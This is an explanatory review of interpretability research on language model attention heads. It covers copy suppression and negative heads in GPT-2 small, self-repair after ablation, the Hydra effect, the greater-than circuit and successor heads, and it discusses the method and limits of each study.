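The QK result means that nearly all of the head's effect comes from attending to tokens that the model already predicts. The OV part loses more, perhaps partly because it keeps only the direction of the exact word and so discards some of the suppression of related words. The description fits best where the head matters most, with the combined ablation explaining 88.1% of the head's effect in the 1% of completions that plain ablation changed most.

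The 76.9% is a share of KL divergence, not the share of tokens on which the head suppresses copying or the share of the head's benefit that comes from copy suppression. It also isn't the share of the change in logits that the ablation preserves, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change. In the invented example, suppose an ablation kept only half of the suppression and lowered the logit for "love" by 1 instead of 2. The divergence from the normal output would be 0.111, against 0.462 with no suppression, so the formula would give 76% explained. The real ablation does not shrink every change by the same factor, but the score still overstates how much of the change in logits is preserved.

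Heads that aren't negative can also score well. McDougall and colleagues ran the same procedure on every head in the last three layers. Head 10.7 scored highest, but many others scored above 50%, so its 76.9% should be compared with an ordinary late head's score, not with zero.

The researchers note that the KL divergence also gives little weight to tokens that the model considers unlikely. Suppose a head halves the probability of some token from 0.1% to 0.05%. If that token comes next, the loss rises by 0.69 nats, but the token's term in the KL divergence is less than 0.001. The ablation removes such effects because it keeps only the suppression of strongly predicted tokens. Removing them barely changes the KL divergence. When the researchers used the loss instead, the ablation recovered 82% of the head's net effect, in which increases and decreases on different tokens cancel. It recovered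 only 45% when they counted the size of every change regardless of sign. The lower figure suggests that the head has many small effects, some helpful and some harmful, that copy suppression does not capture.

Finally, the ablation filters the head's real attention weights, so it does not predict when the head will act or how strongly, a limitation noted in the paper. It does show that the part of the output that looks like copy suppression accounts for most of the head's effect. Despite these reservations, this was a much more demanding test than the 2022 templates allowed, because it covered ordinary text and could have failed. The claim that head 10.7 has one main role across its inputs seems well supported, but the exact percentage is less certain.

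### Anti-induction heads

Olsson and colleagues had already seen negative heads in a second setting in 2022, when they noticed that some heads behave like induction heads in reverse. When a text contains "Barack Obama" and later reaches "Barack" again, such a head attends to "Obama" but lowers the logit for "Obama". McDougall and colleagues call these anti-induction heads.

Copy suppression explains this behavior without a special mechanism for repeated sequences. An ordinary induction head first matches the repeated "Barack" and raises the logit of "Obama". A later head that suppresses any predicted token from the context then attends to "Obama" and lowers its logit. This later head doesn't have to find the earlier "Barack" and move one token forward.

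McDougall and colleagues tested the connection across several families of models, including GPT-2 and Pythia. They scored each head on how much it suppressed the correct name in Mary-and-John sentences and how much it suppressed the correct token in a repeated sequence of random tokens. Among heads with positive scores on both, the two scores correlated strongly, and head 10.7 in GPT-2 small ranked highest on both.

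In both tasks, some earlier component copies a token from the context, and that token is the right answer. The tasks otherwise look very different. Random sequences contain no grammar and no givers or receivers, and the Mary-and-John sentences do not repeat a sequence that the answer would continue. Someone who had studied only one of the tasks could easily have described head 10.7 as a head for names or a head for repeated sequences, depending on the task, and the description would have fitted their data.

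The experiments on ordinary text make the shared explanation convincing for head 10.7. For the other heads, the evidence is a correlation among heads that scored above zero on both tasks. The same paper later compared heads on repeated random tokens and on ordinary text, and found some that showed only one of the two behaviors. Some anti-induction heads may therefore work differently.

Because the negative heads depend on earlier copying, they have less to suppress when researchers ablate the name movers. This drop in suppression accounts for 39% of the self-repair on the Mary-and-John task.

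### Why such heads might form

It is strange that training produces one component that copies words and another that undoes the copying. McDougall and colleagues offer three theories of why this happens, and call all of them speculative.

One hypothesis is that negative heads reduce overconfidence. This is close to Wang and colleagues' earlier "hedging" idea, and two measurements fit it. Most heads reduce the entropy of the output, concentrating probability on fewer tokens, but head 10.7 increases it. The researchers also measured calibration, which is how well a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. On their scale, a perfectly calibrated model scores 0 and a model that is always certain scores 1. Most heads pushed GPT-2 small towards overconfidence, while 10.7 and two other negative heads, 11.10 and 8.10, stood out for pushing the other way.

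(The paper adds that removing head 10.7's direct effect turns the model from overconfident to underconfident. This does not fit the other results, since taking away a head that reduces overconfidence should leave the model more overconfident. The sentence may have the direction reversed.)

Another theory is that the heads form to suppress naive copying, and that better calibration is a side effect. Most words are more likely to appear in a text if they have already appeared in it, so early in training a model may learn to repeat words too readily. Later heads may learn to correct this. The theory would explain why the heads don't suppress function words. Seeing "the" hardly changes the chance of seeing it again, so there is little naive copying to correct. But the researchers note that function words fit all three theories, since their unembedding vectors are also unusually short.

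The remaining theory is that negative heads cancel a side effect of sharing the embedding matrix. When a model uses the same matrix to read and predict tokens, the current token's embedding stays in the residual stream and tends to predict that same token again. Consistent with this, the strongest negative heads that McDougall and colleagues found were in GPT-2 small and Stanford's retrained versions of GPT-2, which use one matrix for both. Pythia models use separate matrices but still have negative heads, although weaker ones, so the theory cannot be the whole explanation. Pythia's developers also trained without dropout, so copy suppression does not depend on dropout either.

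To test the naive-copying theory, McDougall and colleagues proposed examining training checkpoints to see whether negative heads form at the same time as copying heads. Two later studies did something similar. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed the Mary-and-John circuit through the training of Pythia models of several sizes. In every model, name movers appeared after about 2 to 8 billion tokens. Copy suppression heads appeared on the same timescale, though at varying speeds and strengths.

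Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, looked more closely at that period in Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. For a time early in training, all three models prefer the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. The smallest model's accuracy in choosing between the two names fell to 32% at training step 2,000, after about 4 billion tokens, while its loss on ordinary text kept improving. Nine more training runs of the same size, with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights, all showed the same dip.

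To find the cause, Dahiya and Blondin used one set of prompts to identify the heads that were doing harm at the low point, then tested those heads on another set. Replacing the heads' outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name improved the logit difference by 0.80 in the smallest model, 0.29 in the middle one and 0.38 in the largest. These heads do copy, because their output shifted towards a substitute name when the researchers inserted that name into what the heads read at the first mention of the repeated name.

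The suppressing head developed later. In the finished 160-million-parameter model, head 8.9 lowers the repeated name's logit the most. At the low point, it put less than 1% of its attention on the second mention of that name and had almost no effect on the name's logit. A thousand steps later, it put 85% of its attention there. Dahiya and Blondin also transplanted the head's final weights into the model at step 2,000 and changed nothing else. The logit difference rose from −0.75 to +0.85, which is 35% of the way to its final value. In the two larger models, the same transplant moved the logit difference 68% and 41% of the way.

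In these models, harmful copying appears before suppression, as the naive-copying theory predicts. But the order does not show that suppression forms because of the copying. Dahiya and Blondin point out that the training data could produce the same order, and that distinguishing the two explanations would require changing the data or intervening during training. They also chose the suppressing heads by their effect on the name task and did not test whether these heads suppress copying in ordinary text. McDougall and colleagues warn more generally that a head's main use in a finished model may not be the reason it formed.

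### What the head's query contains

The account is weakest on how head 10.7 finds the token to suppress. In the QK test, a query made only of a token's unembedding vector was enough to pick out that token. Real queries contain much more, and the test does not show which part of them the head uses.

McDougall and colleagues checked this by recomputing the head's attention on real text. For each context token, they restricted the query to its component along that token's unembedding direction and left the OV circuit unchanged. If the simple account were complete, this should have changed little, but it recovered only 25% of the head's effect, by the same KL measure. Adding the directions of related words to the query and fitting a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary raised this to 61%.

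The researchers doubt that the rest of the query serves an unrelated purpose, for two reasons. First, in 39 of the 57 worst failures (out of 6,000 cases), the head was attending to a capitalised word, which suggests that their reduced query was missing ordinary copy suppression of names. Second, when the unembedding direction mattered a lot for the head's attention, the remaining directions tended to matter a lot too, which would be surprising if their purpose were unrelated. On the Mary-and-John task, both kinds of information come from the name movers, and the part that does *not* point along the name's unembedding is slightly more important, though the researchers could not say what it represents.

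McDougall and colleagues say they long believed that the unembedding was the main input, because every experiment until then had suggested it. They suggest that sparse autoencoders, which researchers had not yet applied to language models on any scale during the project, might identify the missing part. For now, "attends to the predicted token" accurately describes where the head attends but only partly explains how.

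### Other models

Copy suppression clearly exists outside GPT-2 small, though it is less clear that other models have a single head dedicated to it. McDougall and colleagues repeated the QK test on every head in GPT-2 medium, and the two that stood out most were among the three most negative heads on the Mary-and-John task. They also found copy suppression heads in Pythia models with up to about 6 billion parameters.

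Tigges and colleagues found copy suppression heads in the Mary-and-John circuits of all the Pythia models they analysed from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In these models the heads help, because earlier layers have already raised the scores of both names and the heads lower the score of the one that occurs more often, which is the wrong answer. The active negative head in GPT-2 medium had the same effect. These results support the general account more than the 2022 label, which described the heads as working against the right answer. That description was true of one model on one task, but the same operation can help or harm a model depending on which token the earlier layers have raised.

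Copy suppression was much weaker in Llama-2, a newer and larger model family from Meta, than in GPT-2 small. McDougall and colleagues examined the versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters on ordinary text, at positions where the model's top prediction already appeared in the context. Both had heads that suppressed that prediction, such as 26.28 in the smaller model and 30.24 in the larger. On the Mary-and-John task, the researchers could not separate the heads into positive and negative ones. They suggest that models with more heads spread the work across more of them. When they reduced the heads' outputs to unembedding directions, as in the OV part of their ablation, no other head showed copy suppression as cleanly as 10.7.

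*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-2 small on prompts that state a falsehood, such as that the official language of Australia is Indonesian, and then repeat the sentence with the last word missing. The model usually repeated the falsehood, and gave the true answer on only 412 of 10,000 prompts. Multiplying the attention of heads 10.7 and 11.10 to the false word by ten raised that number to 5,274. When random heads in the same layers were changed in the same way, the model still mostly repeated the falsehood.

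One could conclude that the two heads detect falsehoods or recall facts, and earlier work had interpreted them in roughly this way. Campregher and colleagues tested that reading by putting the true answer into the first sentence. A head that suppresses only falsehoods should then do no harm. Instead, strengthening the heads made the model give the true answer less often, in fewer than 70% of cases at ten times the normal attention. The heads suppress the copied word whether it is true or false, which is the cost that the invented example showed for a correct copy. (The experiment exaggerates the size of this cost, since it makes the heads far stronger than they normally are.)

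The heads also don't seem to supply the facts. Suppressing the copy lets another answer through, but that answer has to come from somewhere else. In many prompts the subject already contained the answer, and the strengthened model was right 71% of the time. In the others, it was right only 23% of the time and gave neither the true nor the false answer 45% of the time.

Campregher and colleagues obtained the same result in Pythia-6.9B, where strengthening the relevant heads also suppressed true answers. But the heads in this larger model were more specialised. In GPT-2 small, heads 10.7 and 11.10 worked against the copied word in every category of answer, though with varying strength. In Pythia-6.9B, head 20.18 had a strong effect when the answer was a place or a language, but very little effect when it was an organisation. Two other heads favoured the copied word in some categories and the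 true answer in others, so their average effect was close to zero and a study of the whole dataset would have missed them.

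## 2023 to 2024: from backup heads to self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed the three name movers in 2022, GPT-2 small kept almost all of its preference for the right name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on new prompts in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. The logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers removed the name movers but held the backup heads at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. The backup heads therefore help the model keep its preference for the right name. But the further fall was only about half of the rise in their contribution, presumably because other heads adjusted in turn.

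### With nothing copied, there is nothing to suppress

Some of those other heads are the negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10. Once the name movers are removed, the negative heads have little to suppress, so they subtract less from the right answer's logit. This helps the right answer as much as another head adding the same amount.

McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the self-repair comes from this. For each later head $c$, they recorded its direct contribution to the logit difference before the ablation ($x_c$) and after it ($y_c$). The head's share of the self-repair is

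$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_{i \in C} (y_i - x_i)}$$

where $C$ is the set of components after the name movers. A head that goes from −1.5 to −0.5 adds 1 to the total, although it still works against the right name. The two negative heads together account for 39%. This is a share of the net compensation, so it does not show how much of the original damage the model repaired.

To check that copy suppression explains the 39%, the researchers replaced only the input that the negative heads receive from the name movers, using name mover outputs from prompts with three unrelated names. The two negative heads normally attend mostly to "Mary". After the change, they attended about equally to "Mary" and the first "John", with attention differences of 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10. Their preference for "Mary" therefore comes from the name movers.

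The negative heads also compensate for each other. Once head 10.7 has lowered a token's logit, head 11.10 in the next layer has less to suppress, and if 10.7 is missing, 11.10 suppresses more. This probably explains why, in 2022, removing both heads raised the circuit's logit difference far more than removing either one.

### How backup heads differ

When the name movers predict "Mary", backup heads attend to "Mary" less, whereas negative heads attend to it more. Removing the name movers reverses both changes, so the backup heads add more to the score for "Mary" and the negative heads subtract less from it.

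McDougall and colleagues found this contrast in the weights. They combined the OV matrix of a name mover with the QK matrix of a later head:

$$\text{MLP}_0(W_E)^T\, W_{OV}^T\, W_{QK}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

The resulting table shows how copying one name changes the later head's attention to every name. The researchers ranked 141 names this way, and copied names tended to rank high for negative heads and low for backup heads.

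The researchers could not identify what the backup heads detect in the name movers' output. The backup heads must use some part of it other than the unembedding direction of the copied name, which partly controls the negative heads. In one test, the researchers ablated the name movers and head 10.7 and passed only part of the resulting change into the queries of later heads. Leaving out the unembedding direction made little difference to most backup heads. In another test, they added extra copies of the output of head 9.9, a name mover, to the queries. The part along the unembedding direction was enough to make the negative heads attend more to the name, but it did not reliably make the backup heads attend less to it.

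The name "backup" may also be misleading. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, report that these heads sometimes copy names in general text when nothing is ablated. The heads also began copying names when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Rushing and Nanda do not say how often the heads copy names in general text, but the findings suggest that these are normal copying heads. In the Mary-and-John sentences, an earlier head has usually done the copying already.

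### The Hydra effect

Self-repair also occurs outside GPT-2 small and in tasks other than predicting names. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found it in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one whole layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts.

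They compared each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top prediction with its total effect, which is how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated and everything after it is recomputed. The total effect was smaller for most prompts and layers, even though one would expect it to be at least as large, since later layers also lose an input they may need.

Two responses made up the difference. One came from later attention layers. For example, when the researchers ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads. The other came from late MLP layers. These normally lower the logit of the top prediction, but they lowered it less once the attention layer promoting it was gone. This follows the same logic as copy suppression, though in MLP layers. The balance between the two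 responses shifted with the depth of the ablated layer. When the researchers ablated layer 23 of 32, almost all the compensation came from the MLP layers.

For ablations in the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logits. At layer 23, the size of the loss explained 92% of the variance in the response, which means the compensation was predictable, not that it restored 92% of the loss.

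The model had been trained without dropout, so Wang and colleagues' guess that dropout causes self-repair cannot be the general explanation. McGrath and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training may occasionally break parts of a network, which would favour networks that can cope with the loss.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are still a narrow task. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated one head at a time on ordinary text, replacing its output with its output on unrelated text. For Pythia and the smaller GPT-2 models they used a million tokens. They defined

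$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head had been adding 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, in several model families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama. The repair was usually incomplete, so ablating a head still did some damage on average. It also varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model predicted the correct token more strongly without the head. For head 20.14 in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the head's direct effect on a token was not clearly related to the effect of removing it. They concluded that self-repair is unlikely to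 have a single explanation, and described two mechanisms that contribute to it.

**Normalisation.** In Pythia-1B, even heads in the last layer showed self-repair, although no attention or MLP layer comes after them. The only step left is the final normalisation, LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. A head that supports the prediction tends to point in the same general direction as the rest of the stream. Removing it shortens the stream, so the factor falls to $S'$ and everything that remains is scaled up:

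$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head then lowers the logit by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so a 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the loss. But the rescaling also raises the logits of competing tokens. A competitor at 14, to which the head contributed nothing, rises to 14.28. The gap between the two tokens therefore shrinks from 1 to 0.51, when without rescaling it would have shrunk to 0.5. This kind of self-repair restores the correct token's logit much more than its lead over competing tokens.

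For one head in Pythia-160M, the rescaling went in this direction on 91% of the selected tokens. Averaged over many layers, it made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda call the figure only a rough indication, partly because they had to cap extreme values at 0 and 100%. (They also describe it in places as 30% of self-repair, which is a different quantity.)

**Erasure neurons.** Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. If the early component is removed, the neuron stops subtracting, and the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this "anti-erasure" and found that a few neurons often accounted for much of the compensation. When they ablated head 30.8 in Llama-7B, at least one of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect by itself in over 40% of cases.

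Different neurons compensate on different text. When the researchers ablated a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. Choosing the strongest neurons after the fact also makes the mechanism look simpler than it is. They estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the final layer change a little, in both directions, and that these changes largely cancel.

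### Opposition before any ablation

Copy suppression and erasure neurons both work against the prediction in the intact model, and ablation reveals this by removing what they were opposing. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most self-repair works this way. To test the idea on the Mary-and-John task, they changed two name movers gradually instead of removing them. At $\lambda = 1$ the heads have their normal outputs, at $\lambda = -1$ they have the outputs for the same sentence with the names swapped, and at $\lambda = 0$ they favour neither name. If a later head $r$ responds in proportion, its contribution to the right answer is a straight line:

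$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A negative $\gamma_r$ means that the head supports the right name more as the name movers support it less. Seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers followed such a line, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, followed by backup head 11.2 at −0.13. Backup heads that follow the line already respond to the name movers in the intact model, and ablation moves them further along the line rather than switching them on at some threshold.

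The evidence covers only ten heads, and two of the backup heads showed no measurable response. The lines also describe averages over many prompts, so they do not explain why repair varies so much from token to token. Ahmad and colleagues studied four larger models judging whether statements were true, and found 52 components that opposed the main signal and 16 that reinforced it. Removing the signal also weakens the reinforcing components, which adds to the damage.

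Components often oppose each other in ordinary processing. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. GPT-2 does not show this pattern, so the pattern cannot explain GPT-2's backup heads.

### What ablation misses

Self-repair makes ablation understate what name movers and other components do. Backup heads can also look unimportant, because they have little to do while the name movers work. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

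Rushing and Nanda's results show that testing on ordinary text does not solve the problem. They are not too worried about its effect on the search for circuits, which only requires separating important components from unimportant ones. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out even if ablation understates their effect, but components near the cut-off could be misclassified. Path patching, or holding the normalisation factor fixed, reduces the distortion.

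Gong and colleagues search for backup heads by measuring the effect of removing each head, both in the intact model and without the name movers, and ranking heads by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The method worked less well in twelve tests on several kinds of heads, where its rankings correlated only weakly with measured repair (0.12 on average). Researchers also have to know which components to remove first, and they had identified the name movers by studying a narrow task.

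Model size may affect how much ablation understates a head's importance. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated heads that retrieve the right name in six Pythia models, and compared the models at the point where the ablated heads had contributed 0.5 logits. The 410-million-parameter model recovered all 0.5 logits and ended slightly above its normal logit difference. The 12-billion-parameter model still lost 0.38 of the 0.5 logits.

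Weaker copy suppression seems to be one reason. The suppression heads reduced the correct name's lead by about 1.1 logits in the smaller model but only 0.2 in the larger one, which left much less suppression to release. Tigges and colleagues had found that suppression heads in Pythia help on this task, so the two studies may have picked out different heads. Gupta and colleagues counted only two suppression heads in each model and may have missed others in the larger models. Including any missed heads could change how much of the repair they attribute to copy suppression, but not the finding that the largest model recovered less overall.

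## 2023: from number tasks to successor heads

In 2023 researchers began to apply the methods of the Mary-and-John study to number tasks. Two projects on GPT-2 small, about two months apart, identified the same attention head, 9.1. Gould and colleagues then described heads in many models that turn an item in an ordered sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". They named these successor heads.

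### Predicting a later year

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any two-digit number above 32 continues the sentence sensibly. They generated 10,000 prompts of this kind and scored the model by the probability it gave to later years minus the probability it gave to the start year and earlier ones:

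$$\sum_{y > s} p_y - \sum_{y \le s} p_y$$

Here $s$ is the last two digits of the start year and $p_y$ is the probability of the two-digit number $y$. GPT-2 small scored 81.7%, where 100% would mean that all the probability went to later years.

To find the components responsible, Hanna and colleagues used path patching with a second set of prompts in which the start year ended in "01". Almost any year is later than 1701, so a component that receives this version no longer helps rule out the years up to 1732. Four MLP layers, 8 to 11, had the largest direct effects on the logits, and head 9.1 was the only attention head that stood out. Working backwards from the MLP layers, the researchers added six more heads to the circuit (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11). When the real start year could influence the output only through this circuit, the model kept 89.5% of its score.

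"How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?" argues that attention heads copy the start year to the last position and the MLP layers make the comparison. The head outputs shown, from layers 7 and 8, raise the start year's own score above that of every other token. MLP layers 9 to 11 then raise the scores of the numbers after it. No single neuron in layer 10 can make the comparison, because a neuron only scales a fixed pattern of raised and lowered scores. The patterns of the ten most important neurons, added together, roughly make it.

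The circuit also worked outside its original template. Run on its own, it recovered 98.8% of the model's performance on prompts about an event that started in one year and ended in another, and 88.9% on prompts about price ranges. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", which calls for an earlier year, the model still preferred later years, through the same circuit. On "1732 is smaller than 17", which the circuit could have solved, the model relied on other components and repeated 32. The circuit therefore works on several templates but falls well short of a general ability to compare numbers.

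Hanna and colleagues described head 9.1 only as one of seven heads that pass on the start year.

### Digits, number words and months

At a hackathon two months later, L, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *One is 1*, studied how a model continues common sequences such as "1 2 3 4" or the days of the week, a question from Nanda's list of open problems. They compared five kinds of sequence in GPT-2 small. To damage a prompt, they replaced its last item with a repeat of the one before, so "1 2 3 4" became "1 2 3 3". They ran the model on the damaged prompt with one head's output taken from the intact prompt, and measured how much of the lost logit difference this restored, with 0 meaning none and 1 meaning all.

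| Sequence | Restored by head 9.1 | Restored by the best other head |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.21 | 0.06 (7.10) |
| Number words | 0.30 | 0.05 (0.1 and 8.8) |
| Months | 0.24 | 0.05 (7.10 and 0.1) |
| Days | 0.29 | 0.15 (8.11) |
| Letters | 0.72 | 0.73 (10.7) |

Head 9.1 clearly ranked first for every sequence except letters. GPT-2 small completes few letter sequences correctly, and the researchers used only seven such prompts. Copy suppression may explain why head 10.7 did so well on letters, since lowering the logit of the last letter makes the model less likely to repeat it, but nobody tested this.

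L and colleagues reused the copy score from the Mary-and-John study to see what head 9.1 writes. When the head attends to a number, the tokens it promotes most are often the next number or a later one, and sometimes an earlier one. They suggested the head might work as a "next" head.

They also mean-ablated every attention head except 9.1. The logit difference fell from 4.62 to 1.53 for digits, from 3.42 to 2.11 for number words and from 6.83 to 4.15 for months. Randomly chosen sets of heads averaged 0.9, 0.1 and 1.4. The researchers acknowledge that these figures are shaky. They took the averages from other sequences that also go up by one, so the ablated heads may have kept some of the information the experiment should have removed. They also found no full circuit that came close to the model's performance.

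In GPT-2 medium, head 19.1 looked very similar to 9.1, though the team did not follow this up. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* reports that the same head makes the repeated name a less likely prediction in Mary-and-John sentences. If both descriptions are right, head 19.1 has at least two roles.

### How the successor-head paper relates to these projects

Both projects identified head 9.1, but on different evidence. In the greater-than study, it had an unusually strong direct effect on one task. In *One is 1*, it was important for several sequences, and its output suggested incrementing. (Lan and Barez later examined in detail how much of the circuit such sequences share.) The findings are consistent, since a head that makes the next number and later ones more likely would directly help predict a year that must be later than a given one.

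Gould and colleagues describe the greater-than study as related work that deals mainly with numbers. They present their own paper as extending the *One is 1* result to more models and to a complete path from input token to output. According to the paper, Rhys Gould first found successor heads in GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B, and three other people had worked on an early version in GPT-2 small. Gould and colleagues do not explain which experiment led to the first one, so although the earlier projects located a likely successor head first, they may not have led to this discovery.

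Researchers found head 9.1 by studying a single task, but that task didn't show what the head does. L and colleagues saw its wider role when they compared five sequences. The definition that let researchers look for such heads in other models came from a deliberately broad set of eight sequences, and it can be applied without any prompts.

### The successor score

Gould and colleagues used the effective OV circuit, $W_U W_{OV}\,\text{MLP}_0(W_E)$, to see what a head writes when it attends to a given token. They applied it to these sequences:

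| Sequence | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Numbers | 1 to 200 |
| Number words | one to twenty |
| Ordinal words | first to tenth |
| Days | Monday to Sunday |
| Short forms of days | Mon to Sun |
| Months | January to December |
| Short forms of months | Jan to Dec |
| Letters | A to Z |

They also included variants of these tokens, such as the same word with a space in front. Days and months wrap around, so the successor of "Sunday" is "Monday". In the other sequences the last item has no successor.

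A head passes the test on "Monday" if it gives "Tuesday" the highest logit of all the days. The successor score is the share of tokens on which the head passes, and successor heads are those that score above one half. That threshold is far above chance, because a head with random logits would pass on about one day in seven and one number in 200.

A head that increments only numbers might pass the threshold, because 200 of the list's 294 tokens are numbers, not counting variants. Whether it would pass depends on how the variants shift that balance. Showing that successor heads do more than increment numbers requires a separate score for each sequence, and Gould and colleagues plot these scores for the best heads in Pythia-1.4B, GPT-2 XL and Llama-2 7B. The score also measures only what a head would write if it attended to a token such as "Monday", not whether it ever does.

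### Which models have one

The researchers found successor heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. In Pythia-1.4B, the highest-scoring head, 12.0, scores eight times as high as the next one. No head in GPT-2 Large passes the threshold for a successor head.

The list left out Roman numerals so that they could serve as a separate test. All the Pythia models tested, which had 1 billion parameters or more, scored high on the numerals, but the original Llama-7B did poorly.

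The head seems to do the incrementing, rather than pass on a next item that the first MLP layer has already worked out. To test this, Gould and colleagues converted that layer's output into next-token predictions with a trained version of the logit lens. Less than 1% of the predictions were successors. Instead, they completed common word pairs, such as "first" followed by "time" or "Sunday" followed by "morning".

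A later experiment on three other models is harder to interpret. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, looked for heads that attend from the last item of a sequence to that item itself, and ablated the top five in each model. Accuracy in completing sequences fell by 81 percentage points in OLMo 1B, 38 in Pythia 1B and 2 in OLMoE 1B-7B. Ablating random heads in the same layers lowered accuracy by an average of 58, 21 and 21 points respectively. In OLMoE, ablating heads that attend to the previous token had a much larger effect, lowering accuracy by 58 points.

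Xu selected heads by where they attend, but the successor score depends on what they write, so the chosen heads may not include a successor head. The three models do seem to rely on different heads to complete a sequence, though the experiment doesn't show whether each has a successor head. It is also unclear why GPT-2 small preferred the right name in only 57% of Xu's Mary-and-John prompts, when Wang and colleagues had reported 99.3%.

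### Features for the last digit

One head can increment numbers, months and ordinal words only if it receives something that these tokens have in common. Gould and colleagues first tested whether a token's effective embedding splits into one part for its position in a sequence and another for the sequence itself:

$$\text{MLP}_0(W_E(\text{February})) \approx v_2 + v_{\text{month}}$$

The researchers trained two linear maps to separate a token's position in a sequence from the sequence it belongs to, then combined the position of one token with the sequence of another. The position of "February" and the sequence of "Monday" should give "Tuesday". On pairs held out from training, the combined vector decoded to the right token every time. The method worked on Roman numerals, which the training had not included, except for I, V and X, which are also ordinary letters. For instance, "VII" and "Monday"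 gave "Sunday".

The separation was less clean when the researchers applied the successor head to the combined vectors. The head produced the correct next item for 90% of the held-out pairs but only 12.5% of the Roman numeral combinations. The combined vectors had evidently kept some information about the original sequence along with the position.

To find out how Pythia-1.4B encodes a number's position in the counting sequence, "Successor Heads" used sparse autoencoders trained on the output of the model's first MLP layer. For each number, it removed one feature at a time to find which removal most reduced the probability that the successor head gave to the next number. Numbers with the same last digit often shared this most important feature. Across groups of ten such as 3, 13, 23 and so on up to 93, an average of 58.5% of the numbers in a group had the same one.

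Gould and colleagues call these the mod-10 features, $f_0$ to $f_9$, one for each remainder when a number is divided by 10. The feature $f_2$ is active for "2", "32", "172", "second", "twelve" and "February". When they passed $f_2$ alone through the head, the head's output favored numbers ending in 3.

The features might be a product of the autoencoder, so the researchers looked for them in two other ways. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the last digit from the effective embeddings of the numbers 0 to 500. The directions it learned were similar to the mod-10 features, with an average cosine similarity of 0.71. Without further training, the probe also gave the right digit for 94 of 102 tokens that were not written in digits, including number words, ordinal words, Roman numerals, months and days. It failed on "January", "December", "Friday", "Saturday", "Sunday", "V",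 "X" and "XV".

The researchers then ablated single neurons in the first MLP layer and picked the 16 that mattered most for incrementing. As the input number rose, many of these neurons became active at regular intervals, most commonly every ten numbers. The mod-10 pattern also appeared in autoencoders trained with the same settings on Pythia-2.8B and on a retrained version of GPT-2 medium.

Gould and colleagues trained further probes on numbers to read remainders for every divisor from 2 to 25. The mod-10 probe carried over best to other sequences, even though days repeat every 7 and months every 12. The mod-7 probe got every day of the week wrong, and the mod-12 probe got 8 of the 12 months right, compared with 10 for the mod-10 probe. Because all these probes were trained on numbers, they could not have found a cycle that the model uses only for days.

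### Turning "fifth" into "seventh"

If the last digit is a separate part of a token's representation, it should be possible to swap it. Gould and colleagues tried this with simple addition. In the case of "fifth", they computed

$$\text{MLP}_0(W_E(\text{fifth})) - k f_5 + k f_7$$

and applied the successor head to the result:

1. The effective embedding of "fifth" contains the feature for 5 and information that the token is an ordinal word.
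2. Subtracting $k f_5$ removes the 5. The researchers set $k$ to the size of the embedding's component along $f_5$, so the subtraction removes exactly that component.
3. Adding $k f_7$ puts a 7 in its place, and the vector should now behave like "seventh".
4. The head increments it, and "eighth" gets the highest logit of all the ordinal words.

The information that the answer should be a word such as "eighth" and not the number 8 comes from the rest of the embedding of "fifth", not from any of the steps.

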